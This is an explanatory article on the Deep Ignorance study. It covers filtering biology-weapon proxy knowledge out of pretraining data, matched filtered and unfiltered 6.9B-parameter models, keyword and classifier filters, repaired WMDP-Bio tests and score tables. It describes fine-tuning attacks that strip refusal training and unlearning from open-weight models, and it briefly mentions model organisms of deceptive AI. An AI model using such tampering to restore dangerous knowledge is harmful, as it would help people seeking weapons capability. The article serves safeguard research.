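# Language models trained on filtered data as test models for open-weight safeguards

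## Why safeguards for open-weight models are tested on purpose-built models

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that determine what text the model produces. A developer who publishes them may want the model to lack dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, even after other people modify the weights. The developer can try to achieve this by removing text about the dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

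To test whether filtering training data works as a safeguard, researchers train a small language model from scratch on filtered data and an otherwise identical one on the full data, then try to restore the missing knowledge to the first. In the central example, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built a suite of models with 6.9 billion parameters each.

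### How developers train a language model

A language model begins as a network with random weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the network, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the facts a finished model can state come from pretraining. Many developers end pretraining with annealing, also called midtraining, a short stage on higher-quality and more specialised text. This text includes science, so a developer who filters only the main stage may reintroduce the filtered subject during annealing.

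Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Developers add most of the familiar safeguards at this stage. They use refusal training to teach the model to decline certain requests, and unlearning to try to remove or disable particular knowledge it picked up in pretraining.

Fine-tuning is training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Researchers measure the size of a fine-tuning run in tokens or in steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. Developers fine-tune models during post-training, and anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune them for any purpose.

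### What changes when the weights are public

A company that keeps its model's weights private usually gives users access only through an interface on its own servers, so it can monitor use, screen inputs and outputs, patch flaws, or withdraw the model. It loses nearly all of this control if it publishes the weights. As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, the developer can no longer monitor use centrally, and copies spread quickly and permanently. Users can trivially switch off any separate safety tools shipped with the weights. Others then modify and redistribute the model many times, often across jurisdictions, which makes it hard to find a point at which to intervene. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models, drawn from Kapoor and colleagues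 (2024): broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and its inability to monitor use.

A mistake in a published model is therefore permanent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers of open-weight models need a different margin of safety, because they largely can't use protections that operate during deployment.

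The best open models are also not far behind the best closed ones. Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month average gives a rough idea of how long a new ability might stay behind a monitored interface, but it measures general capability, and the lag in any one dangerous field may differ.

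Withholding the weights would avoid the problem but lose the benefits of open release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open-weight models make research and innovation easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that they distribute power and are easier for safety researchers to study. Its research agenda therefore includes making open models more "tamper resistant", with curating training data as one method.

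Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while processing text. Most tampering is fine-tuning. The attacker has the complete model, can alter any part of it and can try as often as they like, so they are limited only by their computing power, skill and data. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that computing power is much of a limit, because someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. They think good data on the dangerous subject may be scarcer.

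Even without an attacker, a company may accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on the company's own harmless documents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts this among the risks of open release.

Nobody expects a safeguard to hold against unlimited effort under these conditions. Tamper resistance is how much tampering a safeguard withstands before the knowledge returns. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post (2025) distinguishes tamper resistance from "tamper-robustness" and claims only tamper resistance, the weaker property, for filtering. EleutherAI hopes this is enough against people who are short of data.

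### Suppressed knowledge and knowledge never learned

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of the knowledge in its weights intact. A model that refuses to explain a laboratory technique may well have learned it in pretraining, in which case a user can get the explanation by fine-tuning away the refusals. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself by training the model to do badly on a chosen subject.

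The evidence that the knowledge does disappear is poor. O'Brien and colleagues cite nine studies for the claim that fine-tuning consistently undoes existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps or fewer. If the knowledge were gone, an attacker would have to teach it again, and a few hundred steps is very little training for a whole field. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the head of O'Brien and colleagues' paper, offer the explanation that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning on a related task revives them. Other work has found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can break such safeguards. This is even harder to reconcile with real removal, since text that contains nothing about a subject cannot have taught it. In November 2025, the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*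 described technical safeguards for open-weight models, including unlearning, as immature.

Filtering is based on the idea that if a model never learned something, tampering can't uncover it, and an attacker must supply the subject matter and teach it to the model. EleutherAI's intuition is that even a model jailbroken to ignore all its refusal training is of little help on a subject it learned nothing about. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) similarly describes the aim as denying the model the knowledge entirely instead of suppressing it afterwards.

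This is plausible, but it could be wrong for three reasons. The filter may miss enough documents that the model still learns the subject. The model may be able to infer much of the removed material from the harmless science that remains. Or the missing knowledge may be so quick to teach that removing it causes little delay. These are all questions of quantity that argument alone will not settle.

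### Why an existing model cannot settle the question

Attacking a published model whose developer filtered the training data is a poor way to test that safeguard, because outsiders can't isolate the filter's effect. Several developers have mentioned such filtering, but according to EleutherAI none has described the method, the amount of text removed or the measured effect on what the model can do. If such a model does badly on a test of dangerous biology, the reason may be the filter, the model's size or a shortage of biology in the original data.

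Full disclosure would be of limited help, because there would still be no second version of the same model trained on the missing text. Another company's unfiltered model is a bad substitute, since it probably differs in size, design, data and length of training. Researchers also cannot make a filtered version from a finished model, because removing knowledge from its weights is unlearning, the method whose reliability is in doubt.

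The remaining option is to train a model from scratch, which few groups outside companies have done in public. EleutherAI says that the expense keeps academic and non-profit researchers from pretraining models, and that companies say little about their own pretraining because of commercial competition and fear of copyright suits.

### The counterfactual comparison

Researchers train a filtered model and an unfiltered baseline to find out what the same model could have done if the removed text had stayed in. They train the filtered model on data without the documents, tokens or sequences about the chosen subject, and the baseline on the full data. Both models have the same architecture, training settings and total number of training tokens.

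Filtering shrinks the dataset, and a model trained on less text is likely to be worse at everything, including the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their filtered models for slightly more than one full pass through the remaining data, so that their token counts matched the unfiltered model's. Because the models differ only in their data, EleutherAI treats a gap between them as caused by the filtering.

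Researchers then compare the two models on two kinds of knowledge. Target knowledge is what the filter should keep out. Retained knowledge is everything that the model should keep, including harmless knowledge that lies close to the target, such as school biology next to the study of dangerous viruses. Let *U* be the baseline's score on a test of target knowledge, *F*(0) the filtered model's score before any tampering, and *F*(*n*) its score after fine-tuning on *n* tokens. The comparison gives three measurements:

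- *U* − *F*(0), the amount of target knowledge that filtering prevented;
- the smallest *n* at which *F*(*n*) reaches *U*, called the recovery cost, which one can also state in computing power or money;
- the difference between the two models on tests of retained knowledge, which is the side damage.

Researchers therefore need the baseline's score to judge whether an attack has restored a model's knowledge. They can also add a post-training safeguard to a copy of the baseline and attack that copy in the same way, which lets them compare filtering with other safeguards from the same starting point.

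The resources measured for recovery apply only to the attack tested. A more skilful attacker, or one with better data, might need less, so the measurement is an upper bound on the minimum needed. If an attack runs out of budget before reaching *U*, the experiment shows that this attack needs more, but another attack might reach *U* within the same budget.

The unfiltered baseline is meant to learn the target knowledge, so publishing a matched pair for real weapons knowledge would mean publishing a model that has it. Researchers avoid this by using proxy knowledge, which is harmless and stands in for the dangerous kind. EleutherAI says this is why it can be fairly open about data and results. But researchers then have to infer from the proxy results whether a safeguard would also work for dangerous knowledge.

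### The term "model organism"

Researchers call a model of this kind a model organism, meaning one built to have a chosen property so that they can study that property under controlled conditions. The term comes from biology. Ankeny and Leonelli's *Model Organisms* (2020) defines model organisms in the most general terms as non-human species that biologists study extensively, hoping that the findings will carry over to other species, especially humans. It traces aspects of the concept to research programmes of the 1960s and 1970s. The term spread with the genome projects of the 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) dates its formal recognition to 2000, when the US National Institutes of Health designated a list that included the mouse, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and budding yeast.

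Much of these species' usefulness comes from standardisation. The Wistar Institute standardised rats in 1906, and because the animals varied little, other laboratories could reproduce results more easily. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Marcel Weber holds that model organisms are valuable for inferring causes because scientists can intervene on them in a controlled way. Of the philosophical accounts, this one fits filtered models best. Comparing a filtered model with its baseline is rather like comparing a laboratory strain that has one gene disabled with the ordinary strain.

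The analogy with biology is weaker for extrapolation. Biologists can appeal to common ancestry when they extend a result from flies to humans, though Ankeny and Leonelli write that each such claim still needs its own empirical support. A small research model and a large commercial one are only similar in construction, so researchers have to support extrapolation between them with experiments at several sizes.

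*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) popularised the phrase "model organism" in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The paper, from the AI company Anthropic, proposed "in vitro demonstrations" of dangerous failures, especially of models that deceive the people training them. A model that deceives well will escape detection, so testing a detection method on ordinary models can't show whether it works. Hubinger and colleagues therefore wanted to test the methods first on models built to be deceptive, where the right answer is known. They also described a trade-off. Heavily steering a model to misbehave shows only that the behaviour is possible, while misbehaviour that arises in normal training is evidence of how likely it is.

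O'Brien and colleagues applied the term "model organisms" to safeguards. The first item on their list of future work is "Improved Model Organisms of Open-Weight Safeguards", meaning models that are larger, more capable or able to handle more than text. Filtered models are built to lack certain knowledge rather than to behave badly. They rate fairly well on the scale of realism that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, since a developer could filter data in the same way, though the training run would be much larger.

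In 2023, Biderman and colleagues released Pythia, a controlled family of public models for analysing language models "across training and scaling". Its models come in a range of sizes and were trained on the same data in the same order, so a researcher can trace a difference between them to size or to the amount of training. The Deep Ignorance models use the architecture of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, but they are all the same size and differ in their training data.

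Models built for testing safeguards are poor by product standards. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the training that makes a model a fluent chatbot and stopped pretraining once their models scored 50% on a public biology test. They say these models do not compete with others of the same size. They used the rest of their computing budget for more filtering experiments.

A model organism also differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers need benchmarks to measure a filtered model's knowledge of the target subject, but they can experiment on the model itself. They can fine-tune it or examine how the subject's absence affects its network. They can compare it with a model that has undergone unlearning, to check how closely that model resembles one that never learned the subject.

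## How a filtered model and its unfiltered baseline are built

To build a filtered model, researchers must choose a subject to remove and find a way to recognise text about it among hundreds of millions of documents. For the Deep Ignorance suite, O'Brien and colleagues chose biology relevant to biological weapons. People often cite such weapons as a threat from AI, and unlearning researchers already had a public test for knowledge of this subject, WMDP-Bio.

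### The target and the labelled papers

WMDP-Bio has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions by subject-matter experts on topics such as virology, viral vectors and bioterrorism. The questions cover proxy knowledge, which is background that someone would need before working on a biological weapon. Li and colleagues (2024), who made the test, also compiled two collections of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. One has 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, including those the test questions were based on, and the other has 66,360 papers on general biology.

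The need for these collections was a practical reason to use a proxy, besides the freedom to publish. Anyone building a filter needs examples of what it should catch, and anyone testing the filtered model needs text on the same subject to fine-tune it with. If the researchers had used real weapons knowledge, they would have had to collect dangerous documents. Even with the proxy, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filters removed and blacked out the parts of their prompts that describe what counts as a biological threat.

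Because the researchers used an existing test, they also did not have to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable biology. They acknowledge that a developer with a real product would have to draw one, and that doing so usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit. In the experiment, a target document is one that resembles the papers in Li and colleagues' proxy collection. A developer filtering for another subject would need a comparable collection, which may be expensive. Li and colleagues put the cost of making their datasets and tests at over $200,000.

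### The keyword list

The filter starts with a list of 6,178 scientific terms. According to the paper's appendix, O'Brien and colleagues drew the list from 15,231 proxy papers. The main text describes it as drawn from all 24,453, but that total includes papers they held back for choosing settings and for testing. They gave each of the 15,231 papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and asked it for technical terms that rarely occur outside scientific writing. The prompt excluded words that became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as "lockdown". They then gave the same model each term on its own and kept only the terms it classed as relevant to biological risk.

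Finally, they dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in the proxy papers. This rule is lenient, since up to 60% of a term's occurrences can still come from ordinary biology. A random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly".

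A program searches every document for these terms and flags any that contain two or more. In the pretraining data, 91.58% of documents passed, compared with 90.64% in the annealing data. The search is a simple text lookup, so it runs on ordinary processors and is easy to split across many machines.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on labelled documents that they had not used to build it. The list flagged 98% of the proxy documents (its recall), but only 58% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents (its precision). Precision fell to 44% when they added web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled.

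The 98% recall applies mainly to scientific papers, and nobody has measured recall for the open web. The proxy documents in the test were scientific papers, machine-made rewrites of those papers, or web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. The test could not have included a web page that discusses the subject in plain language with fewer than two listed terms.

The same labels give a rough estimate of the list's precision on web text. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web pages and put about 8,500 of them, or 11%, in the proxy class. If those pages were typical, nearly nine in ten of the web pages the list flagged were harmless. The true proportion may be higher, because Llama's instructions were to put borderline cases in the proxy class.

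### The classifier

O'Brien and colleagues passed flagged documents to a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to keep some of the harmless ones. They made the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large on 198,184 labelled documents, of which 67,517 were examples of proxy knowledge. ModernBERT-Large is tiny compared with the language models trained on the filtered data.

Just over a third of the examples came from Li and colleagues' collections, which were already labelled. Those are nearly all scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge in a news article or a lecture transcript. The researchers therefore used a smaller Llama model to rewrite all the proxy papers in the training set, and some of the general biology papers, as lectures, exams and articles. These rewrites made up about another third of the examples. The remaining 30%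 were the web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. The harmless examples also included texts on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law, so that the classifier would not flag all technical writing.

The classifier gives a text a probability of containing proxy knowledge. When a document was too long to process at once, the researchers split it into chunks, and they removed the whole document if any one chunk scored above a threshold. They set this threshold at 0.0105, so an estimated probability of slightly more than 1% for a single chunk was enough to remove a document. At this setting the classifier removed about 5% of the annealing documents. They did little further tuning, because they were worried about overfitting. (Some later researchers remove individual tokens instead of whole documents.)

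The classifier receives only the documents that the keyword list flags, so it can restore harmless documents but cannot catch harmful ones that the list missed. The two stages together therefore cannot have higher recall than the list alone.

### Strong and weak filtering

The researchers call it strong filtering when they remove every document the keyword list flags, and weak filtering when they remove only the flagged documents that also score above the classifier's threshold. Strong filtering removes more of the target material but also more of everything else.

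In pretraining, the list alone removed 8.42% of 409,935,485 documents, or about 34.5 million. Of the about 89 million annealing documents, strong filtering removed 9.36% (about 8.3 million) and weak filtering removed 4.96% (about 4.4 million). The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the annealing documents that the list had flagged.

Filtering the annealing data also lowers its share of science, because most of the removed documents come from scientific papers and web pages. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These are mostly harmless texts that use the field's vocabulary, so the share of scientific text stayed close to the baseline's. The strong filter has no classifier to clear flagged documents, so a model that uses its output is trained on less biology of every kind.

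The names of the released models are easy to confuse with the names in the paper. The paper's "Weak Filter" model had strong filtering in pretraining and weak filtering in annealing. A different released model, with "weak filter" in its name, had weak filtering in both stages. EleutherAI's model card, the documentation published with the weights, lists the filter variants.

| Name in the paper's main experiments | Released model (each name begins "deep-ignorance-") | Pretraining filter | Annealing filter |
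|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | unfiltered | none | none |
| Strong Filter | e2e-strong-filter | list only | list only |
| **Weak Filter** | strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal | list only | list and classifier |
| none | e2e-weak-filter | list and classifier | list and classifier |
| none | weak-filter-pt-strong-filter-anneal | list and classifier | list only |
| none | e2e-extra-weak-filter | list and classifier, threshold 0.5 | list and classifier, threshold 0.5 |

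The paper's table of released models adds to the confusion by putting the asterisk for models tested in the main experiments beside "e2e-weak-filter" and not the mixed model. But the paper's main text links its "Weak Filter" to the mixed model, the model card recommends the mixed model as one of those studied most, and the scores reported for the "Weak Filter" are close to the mixed model's. The mixed model is therefore the better one to download for reproducing the published attacks.

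O'Brien and colleagues trained the other combinations to see how the choice of filter at each stage affects the result. Using the list alone at every stage gave the lowest target score but also lowered general knowledge scores, by less than one percentage point on average. They conclude that the best combination depends on how much general knowledge a developer is willing to lose.

### Pretraining and annealing

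O'Brien and colleagues first trained every model on about 500 billion tokens from a deduplicated version of DCLM, an English-language collection of web pages that its makers had already filtered for quality. They then annealed each model on another 50 billion tokens.

Half of the annealing tokens came from DCLM pages that the models had not met before. The other half consisted mainly of:

- 11.45 billion tokens of scientific papers from the Semantic Scholar database;
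- 8.43 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers;
- 3.68 billion tokens from Wikipedia;
- 1.41 billion tokens from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

They modelled this mixture on that of OLMo 2, a family of openly documented language models, but included more scientific text to raise the baseline's score on WMDP-Bio while keeping the training realistic. If the baseline had learned little about the target, the two models would have performed similarly whether or not the filter worked. The tasks from Flan familiarised the models with question-and-answer formats, so that a low score would be less likely to come from not understanding the test.

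Semantic Scholar supplied only about 2% of all training tokens, but it contains far more material on the target subject than ordinary web pages do, and it comes last in training. The annealing data therefore needed filtering too.

To match the baseline's 550 billion tokens, the filtered models were trained twice on some harmless text, where the baseline was trained on new text. O'Brien and colleagues report the removed share in documents, not tokens, so the amount of repetition has to be estimated from the likely length of those documents. If the removed pretraining documents were of average length, the filtered models needed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.0842), or about 1.09, passes through the remaining pretraining data. Longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

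Each model has 32 layers and processes up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Each weight update used about 4.2 million tokens, and a full run took roughly 131,000 updates. A run lasted about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. The computing contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000.

### The computing cost of training and filtering

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model, from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. The six consists of about two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction and about four to work out how the weights should change. For one of these models, that gives

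6 × (6.86 × 10⁹ parameters) × (5.5 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

For the real runs, O'Brien and colleagues measured a multiplier of 8.32 instead of 6, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. This brings a run to about 3.14 × 10²² operations.

Filtering took an estimated 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the larger estimate of training computation. Against the textbook figure of 2.3 × 10²², the share would be about 1.2%. The 0.83% includes building the filter and applies to the setup that used the most computation, with the classifier used in both pretraining and annealing. About half of the filtering computation went on rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles. Running the finished classifier over all the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the training computation. For the paper's "Weak Filter", which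 uses the classifier only in annealing, the total share is 0.61%.

The keyword list reduces the computation needed for filtering by keeping most documents away from the classifier, but the saving is small compared with the computation used for training. Classifying the flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents took 6.92 × 10¹⁹ operations. If those documents were at least as long as the rest, classifying the whole dataset would have taken at most about 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 2.6% of the training computation. A developer could probably spare that much and would then no longer depend on a keyword list to find the target documents, although a threshold as low as 0.0105 would remove harmless text from the whole dataset and not just from the flagged part.

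Filtering also took more machine time, relative to training, than the operation counts suggest. The filtering run took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 H100 GPUs. If the researchers reserved the whole cluster throughout, that is 2,880 GPU-hours, or about 18% of the 15,632 used to train one model. Much of that time may have gone to work that doesn't use GPUs efficiently. The filtered data can be used to train many models, though, so the filtering time per model falls as the suite grows.

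### What the simple design costs

O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the baseline scored just over 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%, to save computing power for more variants. Other open models with four to eight billion parameters trained on far more text and score between about 61% and 72%. The baseline therefore had some of the knowledge that the filter is meant to remove, but less than a typical released model of its size. Longer training would also expose a filtered model to more of the documents that the filter missed, and might make it better at working out missing facts from the science that remains. The experiment doesn't measure either effect.

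The models use Pythia's architecture, so software that can load Pythia can also load them, which is convenient for people who already study Pythia. But the design is dated, and the context window holds only 2,048 tokens, so the models can't process a long scientific paper in one piece.

The models have not had instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. They can still handle the paper's tests, which are single questions with fixed answers, but EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves, do not follow instructions and work only in English. This rules out some experiments that would be closer to real misuse, such as asking a model to help plan a project over a long conversation. Without instruction-tuned versions, the suite also doesn't show whether ordinary instruction tuning would bring back some of the filtered knowledge, for example through biology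 questions in the tuning data.

O'Brien and colleagues chose simple filters that remove too much, reasoning that missing a target document would harm the experiment more than losing a harmless one. They write that they were surprised by how little removing nearly a tenth of the data harmed the models, and that they now think filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much.

### How the filter's mistakes distort the comparison

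A false negative is a target document that the filter leaves in the training data. If there are many, the filtered model learns part of the subject. Its starting score, *F*(0), rises towards the baseline's score *U*, so the measured effect of filtering shrinks. Fine-tuning may then teach it the rest quickly, because it already knows some of the material. Researchers could wrongly conclude that a model's ignorance of a subject gives little protection, when this model had already learned part of the subject before fine-tuning.

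Some false negatives would not show up in the scores. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how accurate their filters were on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They infer that recall was high because the filtered models scored close to chance on one version of WMDP-Bio. But Li and colleagues wrote the test questions from papers in the same proxy collection that supplied the keyword list and the classifier's examples. A near-chance score is good evidence that the filter caught the knowledge the test covers, but much weaker evidence that it caught related knowledge that appears in other vocabulary, in other kinds of document or outside the test's six topics.

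False positives are harmless documents that the filter removes. Losing them damages knowledge the model was meant to retain, and a reader might blame filtering in general for damage that a better filter would avoid. False positives can also make filtering look more tamper-resistant than it is. A model that has missed much of ordinary virology and immunology as well as the target material needs more training to answer the target questions than one that has missed only the target material. A more precise filter would leave that background knowledge in place, which might make an attacker's job easier.

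False positives are probably very common. Based on the 11% estimate from Llama's labels, about 4 million of the 34.5 million documents removed from pretraining contained proxy knowledge and about 30 million did not. The gap between the filtered model and the baseline therefore measures the effect of removing all of these documents, not only those with proxy knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues looked at a few of the documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data, where the classifier could have kept them. Those from Semantic Scholar were often biomedical, public health or virology papers, which is roughly what the filter was meant to find. The web pages included a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19. The filter removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Most of the StackExchange removals looked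 like mistakes, including a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. The filter also removed a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring, perhaps because the classifier was trained only on English text.

Raising the classifier's threshold reduces over-removal, and the suite includes a model trained on data filtered this way. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. By the scores on EleutherAI's model card, this still achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in target knowledge that the same filter achieved at the lower threshold. The remaining third came from removing documents that the classifier had rated as more likely harmless than not, which supports removing too much if the aim is to keep the target knowledge out. The paper tested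 fine-tuning attacks only on models trained with the two heavier filters, so its results do not distinguish resistance due to missing target knowledge from resistance due to missing the biology around it.

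## Controls for the comparison and for measuring what a model does not know

A filtered model may score badly on questions about the target subject because it doesn't know the subject, or because it had less training, its general abilities were damaged, it lacks most knowledge of biology, or it doesn't understand the test format. Researchers have to rule out the other explanations before they can say that the filter kept the model from learning the target subject in particular. They also need a test that measures knowledge, and guessing well can raise a model's score on the original WMDP-Bio.

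### Clues in the WMDP-Bio answers

WMDP-Bio offers four answers to each question, so picking at random scores about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, probably because question writers add detail to the right answer to make it strictly correct. The unfiltered baseline scores 52.79% on the full test, less than seven points higher. A biology filter does not stop a model from learning to choose long answers, so a filtered model could score well above 25% with no knowledge of the subject.

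Balepur and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can beat chance on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues then tried this on WMDP-Bio with three larger open-weight models. Without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. The test might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers included Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly end in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024. Llama 3.3 scored highest of the three, so leaked questions are probably not the main reason for these scores.

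### Two repaired versions of the test

For the Robust version, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that all three models had answered correctly from the choices alone. This removed 405 questions, or 31.81% of the test, and left 868. If the models' successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions, so they probably relied on many of the same clues.

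This repair leaves some clues in place. Llama 3.3 answered about 696 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer choices alone, and the repair removed only 405 of those. The other 291 or so are still among the 868 Robust questions, so Llama 3.3 scores about 34% on the Robust version without seeing the questions. The same calculation gives about 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2. A score somewhat above 25% on the Robust questions is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

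The repair also discards some questions that test knowledge. A model that knows the subject can sometimes pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question. For example, one discarded question is about what a particular viral enzyme does, and its right answer is an accurate textbook description of that enzyme. The baseline scores 73.33% on the 405 discarded questions, while the main filtered model (the paper's "Weak Filter") scores 56.79% and the Strong Filter model scores 49.14%. If length and phrasing were enough to answer these questions, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference.

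In the cloze version, the model never sees the four answers together. The researchers give it the question, measure how probable it finds each answer as a continuation, and count the most probable one as its choice. For an answer *a* made up of *L* tokens, the score is

*s*(*a*) = (1/*L*) × [log P(*a*₁ | question) + log P(*a*₂ | question, *a*₁) + … ],

with one term for each token. Every extra token lowers the total, so without the division by length, short answers would have a large advantage.

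Some questions don't work in the cloze format, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer or that ask which option is the most effective. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find these and removed 197, leaving 1,076. The cloze version still contains at least 208 of the 405 questions they dropped from the Robust version. This matters less than it would in the original format because the prompt doesn't list the answers for the model to compare, though an answer's wording can still affect its probability.

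Both versions measure factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio doesn't directly measure whether a model could help with a biological weapon. Such help may also require skills such as interpreting images or using tools. They defend the format as practical for models without instruction tuning.

### How far the target scores fall

The model card for the baseline, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, gives scores before any tampering for 15 of the suite's 18 models. On the Robust questions, the baseline scores 42.97% and the main filtered model scores 33.99%. On the cloze questions, they score 36.34% and 26.77%.

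Guessing accounts for 25 points of each score, so a useful way to express the loss is as a share of what the baseline scores above chance, (*U* − *F*(0)) / (*U* − 25):

- Robust: (42.97 − 33.99) / (42.97 − 25) = 8.98 / 17.97, or about 50%;
- cloze: (36.34 − 26.77) / (36.34 − 25) = 9.57 / 11.34, or about 84%.

Filtering removed about half of the above-chance score by one measure and most of it by the other, but the two drops are nearly the same size in points. The percentages differ mainly because the baseline's above-chance score is smaller on the cloze questions.

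Llama 3.3 gets about the same score on the Robust questions without reading them, so I don't think the filtered model's score shows that it kept half of the target knowledge. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may be worse at spotting clues than one ten times its size, so clues may not explain all of the remaining nine points. Knowledge of general biology could also help, because a model that sees all four answers can rule out the ones that conflict with what it learned from harmless text, which the filter was never meant to prevent.

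The cloze score has the opposite problem, because this version can miss knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 4B scores 52.42% on the Robust questions, about nine points more than the baseline, but 36.15% on the cloze questions, slightly less than the baseline. If Gemma does know more of the subject, the cloze version fails to detect the difference. It might also fail to detect a modest amount of knowledge left in a filtered model, so a score near 25% does not show that the model knows nothing. (Later researchers avoided test questions by measuring how well a model predicts text about the target subject.)

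The loss is too large to be explained by the chance selection of test questions. With 868 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 2.3 points, and the drop in the Robust score is nearly four times that. The drop in the cloze score is nearly five times its standard error. The heavier filters' Robust scores, which range from 33.99% to 36.75%, are too close together to rank the filters.

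The table gives the scores in percent. Circuit breaking, in the last two rows, is a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes text about the target. Latent adversarial training strengthens a safeguard by training the model while deliberately disturbing its activations to push it towards the unwanted behaviour.

| Model | Robust | Cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
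|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Weak Filter (main filtered model) | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Strong Filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| e2e-weak-filter | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 |
| weak-filter-pt-strong-filter-anneal | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 |
| e2e-extra-weak-filter | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 | 77.04 | 46.85 | 55.29 |
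| Baseline with circuit breaking | 29.49 | 29.09 | 43.61 | 76.50 | 45.84 | 50.50 |
| Baseline with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.42 | 24.44 | 42.73 | 76.22 | 51.85 | 54.92 |

The circuit-broken models score lower on the Robust questions than any model in the table that had only filtering. Yet they are copies of the baseline, which learned the subject in pretraining. However good the questions are, a low score before tampering therefore can't show whether knowledge is missing or suppressed, so researchers have to attack the models to find out.

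### Less training or general damage

The matched token counts exclude the simplest rival explanation, that the filtered models had less practice at predicting text.

To check for general damage, O'Brien and colleagues used four tests that have little to do with dangerous biology:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, history and philosophy. For this check the researchers left out virology, medical genetics, and school and college biology, which leaves 53 subjects.
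- PIQA tests common sense about everyday physical objects.
- LAMBADA asks the model to predict the last word of a passage. Its makers chose passages in which people can guess the word only if they have read the whole passage.
- HellaSwag asks which of several endings best continues a description of an everyday situation.

For the main filtered model, these scores did not fall along with the WMDP-Bio scores, as they would have if filtering had made the model worse at everything. The model is within half a point of the baseline on MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag. Its average over the four tests is 1.83 points higher than the baseline's, but only about 0.1 points higher without LAMBADA. The MMLU figures in the table are for all 57 subjects.

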